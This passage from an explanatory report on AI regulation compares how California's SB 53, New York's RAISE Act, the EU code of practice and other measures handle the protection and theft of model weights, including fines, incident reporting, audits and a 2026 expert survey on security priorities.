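| New York, RAISE Act | Publish a safety plan that covers security, and follow it | No | A state office; the attorney general can seek fines |

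Under SB 53, a company that breaks its own framework faces a fine of up to $1 million per violation, although Stelling and colleagues note that it is legally unclear what counts as a violation. This may discourage companies from making precise promises. A single exception could violate a promise that two people approve every request for access to weights, while almost nothing could violate a promise to use "appropriate access controls". The maximum fine is also small compared with the value of a model, at little more than 1 per cent of the reported cost of training GPT-4.

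A company's compliance documents may contain more than its voluntary policy does. Anthropic deals with SB 53 in a separate document, and its *voluntary commitments* page describes a Frontier Compliance Framework from December 2025 that covers how the company protects weights.

The rules for reporting a theft differ more than those for preventing one. Under SB 53, a developer must report unauthorised access to model weights, or their theft, as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or injury, so it would not have to report a spy quietly copying a model. The EU code treats the theft of weights as a serious incident in itself, and signatories must report it within five days of learning of it.

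Illinois has a law on audits. Audits can add an independent check, but an auditor who looks only at records can miss access reviews in which managers approved everything. The White House accord of September 2026 is voluntary, so a company that falls short of it faces no legal penalty.

Auditors also need an agreed way to judge an AI developer's security. For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and research what the field needs most. Protocols for auditing the security of AI companies ranked seventh in importance. Specifications for rigorous red-team exercises ranked second in cost-effectiveness, behind a shared collection of guidance. Three of the researchers work for Irregular, which sells audits and red-teaming to AI developers and could profit from both proposals. They disclose this, and RAND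 had independent reviewers check the recommendations for bias. Gupta reports that Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser who had no part in the study, told the Financial Times that developers "should frankly be required to do a lot more".
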